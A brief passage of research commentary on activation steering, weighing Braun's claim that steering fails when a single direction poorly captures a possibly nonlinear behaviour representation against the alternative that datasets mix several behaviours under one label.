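Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour, which may be nonlinear. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the differences would also point in different directions if a dataset mixed several behaviours under one label, even if the model represented each one along a single direction.
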